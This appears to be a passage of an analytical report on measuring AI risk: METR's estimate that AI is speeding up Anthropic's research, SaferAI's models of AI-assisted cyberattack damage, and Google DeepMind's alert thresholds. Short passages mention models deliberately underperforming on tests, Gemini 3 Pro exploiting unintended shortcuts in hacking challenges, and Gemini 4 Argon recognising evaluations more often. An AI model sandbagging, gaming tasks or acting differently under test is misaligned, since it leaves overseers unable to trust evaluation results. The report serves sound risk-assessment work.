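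Neither range shows whether growth has doubled. If the statistical interval is read as a probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. An alarm set at exactly 2 would be close to a coin toss, whereas a warning level of 1.5 would be at the bottom of the interval.

### How the estimate depends on the analyst's choices

The clearest case is the inclusion of unreleased models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model) had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anyone with data on only the public models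 could still argue that the Mythos models were one large jump rather than a change in the rate of progress. Todd likewise treated Mythos as a single data point.

Including internal models is right for a warning, because Anthropic's researchers use them. But the analyst has to treat the earlier and later periods the same way. Suppose a developer always releases a model two months after finishing it. If the analyst dates the older models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, 14 months of progress appear to fit into 12, which gives a ratio of 1.17 even though progress hasn't accelerated. METR's data did include an unreleased model from 2022, so the internal models were not all recent.

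The newest models also have the most influence on a slope. If five models are spaced evenly over a year and the last one's score is five points too high, the fitted slope rises by four points a year. With an earlier growth rate of 15 points a year, that would raise a ratio of 1.9 to about 2.2. One lucky result, or one benchmark whose answers had leaked into the training data, could therefore push the estimate over the threshold.

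The date that separates the two periods also matters. A hypothetical company illustrates how much. It improves by one point a month from March 2024 to April 2026, then by three points a month until October 2026.

| Date chosen for the break | Average monthly growth before | Average monthly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 1.7 |
| October 2025 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
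| April 2026 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| July 2026 | 1.21 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

All four ratios describe the same company. A break that comes too early mixes slow months with the fast ones and makes the acceleration look smaller. Searching for the date with the highest ratio makes it look larger, because random variation will usually produce some acceleration at one date or another. A developer could avoid both problems by fixing the comparison in advance, for example the last 12 months against the 24 before them.

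The ratio also depends on which growth rate counts as normal. According to Infobae, one of METR's reservations is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the measured one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The ratio could also be too low, because METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further very recently, which a full-year average would partly hide.

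### Epoch's test on four metrics

Epoch AI had already used four metrics in April 2026 to examine whether progress was accelerating across the industry. Two were the ECI and METR's time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI built the other two with the same kind of logistic curve, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

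The researchers tested eight curves on each metric, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four metrics. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit those three best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The researchers used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steady doubling every few months would not have counted as acceleration.

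WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up because recent training has not focused on such conditions. This is plausible, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

These results support METR's in one respect, since progress on several measures has sped up. But the change that Epoch AI found began with the reasoning models of 2024, which falls inside METR's baseline period. Suppose Anthropic's growth rate had risen 2.5-fold halfway through that period. The baseline average would then be 1.75 times the original rate, and growth at 1.9 times that average would be only 1.33 times the rate just before October 2025. Much of the measured acceleration would come from the earlier rise, which the baseline average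 only partly reflects. The published figures don't show that this happened at Anthropic, but 1.33 is within the range that METR would not find surprising.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Epoch AI's three accelerating metrics consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Developers can therefore improve a model's performance on them faster than on work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run.

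The AECI has the same bias, which is why METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Naam makes a stronger version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark makers tend to leave out messy tasks because they need a clear success or failure. Naam reads internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that at OpenAI the length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not released equally detailed figures. The criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt how general the acceleration is, but it does not contradict METR's measurement.

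Growth in the AECI may also understate growth in real-world effects. METR observed that this has sometimes happened, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening. It can happen when a small gain in reliability makes a model useful for a whole job instead of parts of it.

### What moved the index and what caused the acceleration

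Anyone with the full table of scores can find out which benchmarks account for the rise in the index by refitting it without some of them. Why Anthropic's models improved so quickly is a separate question that refitting can't answer. A programming benchmark might account for most of a rise that was due to better training data. If AI assistance had instead improved every part of the research, all the benchmarks would rise together, and leaving out any one of them would change little.

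METR looked for the cause among the inputs to AI development. It had Anthropic's figures and was confident that training compute was not the reason. More compute usually produces better models, but compute had also been growing before October 2025, so it could explain faster progress only if its own growth had sped up.

Some other input must then have grown unusually fast. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because each improvement tends to take more effort than the last. The natural explanation is AI assistance, which expanded enormously during the year. According to Infobae, METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Elimination is weaker evidence than an experiment because it depends on having thought of every alternative, and Anthropic was also growing in other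 ways. The best evidence would come from giving some research teams less access to AI and comparing their progress with that of other teams, but a company trying to stay ahead of competitors has little reason to do that.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them.

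Even if the answers were accurate, a 12-fold gain for individuals would not mean that the company moved 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share s of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, and the two parts have to follow each other, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

With s = 0.55, the overall speed-up is about 2, so a 12-fold gain on just over half the work is compatible with METR's estimate, as are many other combinations of gain and share. The remaining 45% of the work might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to do next.

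Self-reported gains are lower outside Anthropic. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question, and 3 times in speed. People evidently finish tasks faster without producing proportionately more value, perhaps because some of those tasks would not have been worth doing before.

Counts of lines of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If each line is as good and as concise as before, a researcher's effective output more than doubles in every standard economic model that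 Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about quality, because writing code takes less effort when a model does it, and people may then accept longer programs. Kwa's estimate also covers only a researcher's output, while a company's progress depends on computing power as well.

### The dispute over the threshold

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic's last published position, in an August report, was that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR published a review of that report on the same day as the assessment. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and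 concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Part of the disagreement may come from the different comparisons. Suppose growth is 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase of 0.9. Without the additional AI help, growth would be 1.18 times the earlier rate, so that help makes Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. But researchers were already using AI before October 2025. If it made them 24% faster then, the full effect of AI is 1.6 × 1.24, or about 2. Whether Anthropic has crossed the line on this reading depends on how useful AI was in 2024 and 2025, which nobody measured well.

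Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered METR on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his full statement. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He neither confirmed nor denied that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but promised a report, within weeks, on the speed of progress and on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

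This leaves the developer, which would bear the burden of any response, to decide whether its own alarm has gone off. Anthropic could have reduced the room for dispute by specifying the index, the baseline period, the models to include and the ratio in advance.

Some outside forecasters had also expected much less. According to the newsletter thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. So METR's conclusion can't simply be what its staff already believed.

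### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they rested on redacted material. The redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power for experiments. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as more information arrived.

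McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, since a warning about acceleration would partly defeat its purpose if it helped others accelerate. But the public can now see the AECI estimate and little of the evidence that METR considered more informative. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence. A second reviewer with the same access would help more than additional summaries. The newsletter goes further and calls for Congress to subpoena the full report.

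In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on an internal survey about the use of Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, which matters in a small survey. Even if 15 people chosen at random all answer no, up to 18% of all staff could still answer yes, at the 95% confidence level.

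METR also objected to the logic of the February report, which focused on whether the model could fully automate research and so overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research well before that point. METR later found that this had happened. Staff told it that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than from AI working alone, so an alarm set to trigger only at full automation would not have gone off.

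METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of Anthropic's evidence was not public. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and measures that would give earlier notice of progress.

### Anthropic's three measures

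In September 2026, Anthropic published three measures of this kind in a post on the pace of AI development. They cover how much of its research AI has automated, its oversight of AI agents, and the computing power it devotes to safety. The company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The automation measure could give earlier notice than the AECI, because researchers have to use a model before their work with it can produce a better one. It also gives evidence about the cause of an acceleration, which no benchmark does. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in a project, the error will affect every rating, and it may change when Anthropic switches to a new model for the ratings, which is when the company most needs a stable measure.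 Having people rate some of the same projects would show how large the error is.

Two figures are also too few for a forecast. If the share was 1% in February, a straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027, while a logistic curve reaches it in October 2026. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which thezvi quotes, is slower than both at first. In it, Claude leads the research by mid-2027, and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

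The measures of oversight and safety compute resemble what Campos and colleagues call key control indicators, because they describe the response rather than the danger. Anthropic publishes the three measures separately. A developer could link them with a rule, such as a minimum level of oversight for each level of automation, and apply it every month without waiting for enough new models to estimate a slope.

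## From test scores to expected damage: quantitative models of AI misuse risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), describes how to turn benchmark scores into an estimate of harm, such as dollars of damage per year. The indices from EuroSafeAI and Concordia AI measure risk in points, and a capability index measures ability in points, but none of them estimates how much damage to expect. A companion report applies the method to cyberattacks.

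### The six steps

Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The paper's example categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are realistic, common in the past or likely to change most with AI.

The second step splits each scenario into factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

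The chance of success is itself a product, with one factor for each stage of the attack, because the attacker must complete every stage. Splitting a factor further makes each question easier to answer, but analysts may then leave out routes that an expert answering a broader question would have considered.

Third, the analysts estimate every factor as if attackers got no useful help from AI. They use statistics and case histories, and an outside expert reviews the figures. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but three errors are too few to rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors.

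The fourth step is to choose a key risk indicator, usually a benchmark, for each factor. A benchmark should be relevant to the factor and hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks. Analysts must also be able to rank the tasks by difficulty. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and each covers only the model tested.

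In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the factor. They look at one task and imagine an AI model that reliably solves it and all easier tasks, but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate the factor's value if attackers had that model. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. After a group discussion, everyone answers again. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this approach with one benchmark and one factor.

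Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible damage, which shows the uncertainty as well as the average.

Multiplying each expert's factors together before averaging across experts gives a different result from averaging each factor first. If one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none of them, their damage estimates are 16 times the baseline and 1 times the baseline, which average to 8.5 times. Averaging their answers for each factor and then multiplying gives 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times the baseline.

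### A simple case

Ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. Of these attempts, 5% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage:

10 × 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year

With AI, each group makes 30 attempts and 8% of them succeed:

10 × 30 × 0.08 × $1 million = $24 million a year

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each factor's share of the rise no longer depends on which change comes first:

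| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Logarithm | Share of rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Attempts per group | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 46% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 0.470 | 54% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | $10 million | $24 million | 2.4 | 0.875 | 100% |

These logarithms are also the Shapley values for the logarithm of the total, and SaferAI's cyber report uses them. Its percentages need care when a factor falls, because the report divides by the sum of the changes' absolute values. If one factor rose by half and another fell by a fifth, their shares would be 65% and −35%, although total damage would have risen by only 20%.

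The four factors, unlike the inputs of a weighted average, form a chain of causes, and a 10% rise in any of them raises expected damage by 10%.

The result is also in dollars, so people can compare it with the cost of a safeguard. A safeguard that lowered the chance of success from 8% to 6% would prevent $6 million of damage a year, so it would be worth buying for less than that. Nobody could say what a six-point change in EuroSafeAI's index is worth. Regulators could set a limit in dollars too, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares estimated harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview with a legal benchmark of $1 billion.

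### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They chose two indicators from more than 20 benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

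The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for only one scenario, in which professional criminal groups use ransomware against small companies. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

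For the ransomware scenario, the baseline without AI was:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

About $20 million of this is ransom payments, and the rest is the cost of recovery. Murray and colleagues checked the ransom figure by scaling it up from the scenario's 100 criminals to the roughly 3,000 people they think work in the trade. This gave $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million in actual payments for 2024. The calculation assumes that 30% of victims pay. One survey found 56%, which would nearly double the result but still leave it at the right order of magnitude. The check covers only the baseline without AI, for which data exist.

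With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and damage from amateur phishing rose most. Expected damage was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the damage.

Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall also has a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team fitted a distribution with this mean:

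mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With low, most likely and high values of 5, 10 and 60, the mean is 17.5. If a simulated expert lowers the high value to 20, the mean drops to 10.8 and expected damage falls by 38%, without any change in the most likely value. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges like this. The narrowing may also have made the increases in other scenarios look too small.

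The human experts expected much larger effects than the simulated ones. For the ransomware scenario, their estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as high. Their estimates were also very uncertain, with a mean above the 75th percentile of the simulated results. In a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), the top of the 90% range would then be at least 85 times the bottom.

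No single factor drove the increase across the nine scenarios. The factor that mattered most in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought more attempts would increase the risk of detection and require equipment the attackers lacked. The problem with narrowed ranges also applies to these attributions, since a factor can seem to fall for purely statistical reasons. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on only one of them would not have made the total precise.

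Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider them more useful for comparing risks.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The method has no nominal weights, but the experts' answers in the fifth step act much like weights because they determine how much a better score raises the expected damage. The questions are hard because an expert has to judge, from a model's success on a hacking puzzle, how much it would help a criminal group complete one stage of a real attack. Some experts told SaferAI that the task they had to consider was not really relevant to that stage. Murray and colleagues accept that neither benchmark is likely to reveal much about the size of ransom payments.

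The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and for quantities the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even the simulated experts' answers for the ransomware scenario covered a wide range:

| Number of criminal groups | Most likely | 90% range |
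|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| AI that solves both benchmarks | 18 | 5 to 64 |

The expected effect of such a large advance in AI is small compared with the uncertainty at either level.

A wide range is useful if it shows when an expert is unsure, so Murray and colleagues checked whether human experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38, so some were probably overconfident. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task in a benchmark.

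The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of groups, the attempts and the damage per success were each half the human estimate, the total would be an eighth of the human total, which could explain most of the tenfold gap.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because AI models are estimating the risk from models like themselves. At the first study's price, human estimates for the other eight scenarios would cost about $80,000, which is little compared with the damage at stake. Finding enough willing experts may be the bigger obstacle.

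Benchmarks also go out of date. The late-2025 models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and AI has improved greatly since then. Once a model reaches the maximum score on both benchmarks, the estimate can't rise for more capable models, so it is at best a lower bound. SaferAI is adding other indicators, including tests in realistic simulated networks and records of incidents.

Some benchmarks are also better indicators than others. The human experts' estimate of total damage depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench. SaferAI attributes this to the BountyBench tasks being harder and more realistic, but the five tasks chosen from BountyBench may simply have covered a wider range of difficulty.

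Measurements could replace the experts' judgement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes trials that measure how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, followed by a regression that predicts this help from benchmark scores. Developers could then estimate a new model's effect from its scores and run further trials only in doubtful cases. This would link the scores to observed behaviour, but it needs many trials. With ten benchmarks and only eight trials, many different sets of coefficients would fit the data perfectly and could give very different predictions for the next model.

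Any such link also depends on accurate scores. If each of the four factors should be 20% higher because testers missed some of a model's ability or the model deliberately underperformed, the total should be about twice as high. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than the uncertainty in any single factor once risk models include it.

### When factors move together

Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume that their factors are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45.

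The simple case shows how much this matters. Each of the four factors now has a lognormal distribution with a 90% range from half its best guess to double it. The median stays at $24 million, but the other results depend on the correlation between the factors:

| Correlation between each pair | 90% range | Average | Chance of more than $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 million to $96 million | $34 million | 19% |
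| 0.5 | $2.7 million to $215 million | $58 million | 29% |
| 1 | $1.5 million to $384 million | $99 million | 33% |

An analyst who assumed independence when the true correlation was 0.5 would underestimate the average by about 40%. If the warning threshold were $50 million in expected damage, the analyst would also fail to issue a warning. This is a reason to publish the whole distribution. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

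SaferAI's method captures some of the dependence because the simulation uses one expert's answers at a time, all the factors depend on the benchmark scores, and experts judge each stage of an attack assuming the previous one succeeded. The team could model the remaining correlations explicitly, but experts would have to estimate those too, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

People's reactions create another kind of dependence. In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a critic, Fabien, pointed out that attacks may multiply when they become more profitable, while defenders may spend more when their losses grow. In the simple case, if the number of groups rose in proportion to the chance of success, 16 groups would cause $38.4 million in damage instead of $24 million. If defenders instead brought the chance of success down to 6%, damage would be $18 million. The authors agreed that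 the biggest drawback of their models for now is probably that they are static. They had left out improved defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

Such reactions also limit what the logarithmic split can show. With 16 groups, it would attribute equal shares of the rise to the number of groups and the chance of success. But the extra groups would have appeared because success had become more likely, so a safeguard that restored the old chance of success would remove both effects.

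Fabien's larger objection was that experts would predict the damage better if SaferAI described the AI model and asked them for the total. The experts could then allow for reactions, new kinds of attack and government intervention, which the formula leaves out. The authors replied that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret broad ones in different ways. They also cited research from 1988 to 1996 that favours narrow questions, but accepted that it may not apply to their models. Fabien answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, the formula only hides their disagreement.

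Neither side has tested its view on this problem. Fabien's approach seems better suited to deciding whether to release a model, which depends mostly on the total. The breakdown is more useful for deciding which defence to pay for. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them, but has not had the time or money. A large gap between the two estimates would suggest that the formula had missed something important, or that the experts had different scenarios in mind.

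### Checking the estimates against events

SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials of AI assistance and then check them against the results. Such trials could test the chance of success, but not how many criminals will take up ransomware.

Data from security companies could test more of the chain. One of the models predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for these companies to notice. Its absence would be strong evidence against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly and other causes could produce the same trend. Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks made without AI to become harder to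 identify, which would leave future studies without a reliable baseline.

The estimates may also be too low because nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can still help compare safeguards, but it can't show that a model is within a safety limit, since the missing scenarios might push the total over the limit.

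Rare disasters are especially easy to miss. If 999 attacks out of 1,000 each cost $0.5 million and one costs $500 million, the average is about $1 million. An expert who thinks only of typical attacks would estimate $0.5 million, about half the true average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

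## Alert thresholds at AI developers: Google DeepMind and its peers

Leading AI developers rely mostly on tests of dangerous abilities, not estimates of damage, to decide whether to strengthen their safeguards. Each company compares the test results with thresholds in its own safety policy. Google DeepMind also sets a lower threshold for each danger, which should give it time to prepare before a model reaches the upper one.

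### Critical levels and the alerts below them

Google calls the upper threshold a critical capability level. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and the critical level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Google has set critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model that reaches one of the misuse levels can go on sale only after Google has added safeguards and its reviewers have accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

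Google sets its alert threshold below the critical level, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains why. If a new model stays below the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. That assumption holds only if abilities grow fairly smoothly, so Google tests at regular intervals and again after any exceptional jump in ability.

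### The cyber alert of 2025

The March 25, 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert. (Google first called this version Preview, then renamed it Experimental when it released a newer Preview in May.) The critical level for this alert was the ability to cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more compared with 2024 AI tools.

Google gave the model two sets of hacking challenges. The easy challenges suit a college student, the medium ones a graduate student, and the hard ones an experienced professional.

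| Challenges solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attacks on simulated servers | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Key skills for real attacks | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Google used the two sets to assess different risks. The model's failure on the hard server challenges was good evidence that it could not carry out whole attacks alone, a capability covered by a separate critical level. But it might still help a human attacker who needed assistance only with stages those challenges leave out. Google assessed that risk with the second set, which covers reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The model solved 21 of the 48 challenges in that set, and this result triggered the alert.

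Google did not publish the score that triggers the alert, or a formula for combining the results. Its 2026 framework allows alert thresholds to draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so experts combine these by judgement rather than by a fixed rule such as "any test" or "all tests". They can therefore discount a faulty test, but outsiders cannot remove one input and recompute the result, as they could with a published score.

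Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, but the number of attempts varies from 10 to 200. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would pass a challenge about 10% of the time in 10 attempts and 87% of the time in 200. Scores based on different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

Google's response plan was to test models more often and speed up work on safeguards. The company repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version, which solved 22 of the 48 key-skills challenges, and concluded that this version was still below the critical level. But it thought a revision in the next few months might reach that level.

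### Later Gemini models

The alert remained in effect in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges. It had found an unintended shortcut in two of them, but Google's experts counted those because they judged that it could probably have solved them properly. By then the company had 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, and the model finished none of them. The experts concluded that it had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level.

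One benchmark was therefore nearly saturated while the score on the other was still zero. A model that scores 0 out of 13 could still be able to solve up to 21% of such challenges, at the 95% confidence level. A test that counts only complete attacks also gives late warning. If an attack has four stages and a model completes each with a probability of 50%, it finishes the whole attack 6% of the time. At 90% per stage, it finishes 66% of the time. Counting completed stages would show the improvement much earlier.

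In September 2025, Google also dropped the tenfold cut in costs from its definition of the critical level. The level now means enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The new definition is closer to what people care about, but it has no number, and the change makes the alerts of 2025 and 2026 hard to compare.

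In biology, the revision came around the time that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For a time Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but further analysis convinced the company that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro was then below the alert threshold under the revised framework, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on a virology test. Google considers the revised framework better calibrated to real harm, and it may be, but the change in the framework probably does more to explain why Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold than any change in the models.

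Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Its model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, reports that the model has stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro but, like it, is above the alert threshold and below the critical level. Two months later, Google added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, and none covers cyberattacks.

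The strongest warning so far came with Gemini 4 Argon. According to the safety report summary quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biology and the tracked level for evading oversight. The wording is awkward because any model above an alert threshold is approaching the critical level in some sense. The newsletter also notes that Argon recognised when it was being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that it is unclear how much this affected the results.

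The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google released the model on September 30 to a group of trusted cyber defenders first and took part in the US government's voluntary process for early access. Google did the same a month later with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for programming and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon, without safeguards, scored 54.8% on a test of whether software flaws are exploitable. In early November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

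The 2025 alert came about 18 months before Argon, which is plenty of time to build safeguards, though Google had thought the critical level might be only months away. But an alert that stays on for a year and a half cannot distinguish one model from the next. Google's framework allows it to raise an alert threshold if a model sets off the alert while still far from the critical level. That is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but it is also the easiest way to turn off an unwelcome alert. Publishing the old and new values each time would help outsiders tell why the threshold was raised.

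### How far below the critical level an alert should be

The required distance depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer needs:

gap = growth rate × (time between tests + time to respond) + margin for measurement error

The figures in this example are illustrative, not Google's. Suppose that models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, that the developer tests them every three months, and that strengthening the safeguards takes six months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold at one test, gains 3.5 points before the next, and gains another 7 while the developer responds. The measured score may also be too low. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, a margin of 3.3 points covers 95% of cases. The alert threshold then has to be 3.5 + 7 + 3.3 = 13.8 points below the critical level.

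If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the required gap becomes 24.3 points. If a developer left its alert at 13.8 points, growth would use up the 10.5 points not reserved for error in four and a half months. Up to three of those months could pass before the next test, leaving as little as six weeks for a response that takes six months. An acceleration like the one METR measured at Anthropic is therefore a reason to move every other alert as well.

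The other way to regain time is to shorten the two periods in the formula, as the two parts of Google's response plan do. At the faster growth rate, monthly tests would reduce the gap from 24.3 to 19.6 points. Preparing safeguards in advance, so that the response took three months instead of six, would reduce it to 17.3.

The formula assumes steady growth. With an alert 13.8 points below the critical level, a new model that scored 15 points higher than its predecessor could pass both thresholds at once. The error margin covers only random noise, so it would not help if a model deliberately underperformed. A developer that considers misses much worse than false alarms should widen the gap, for the same reason that it would lower a cost-weighted threshold.

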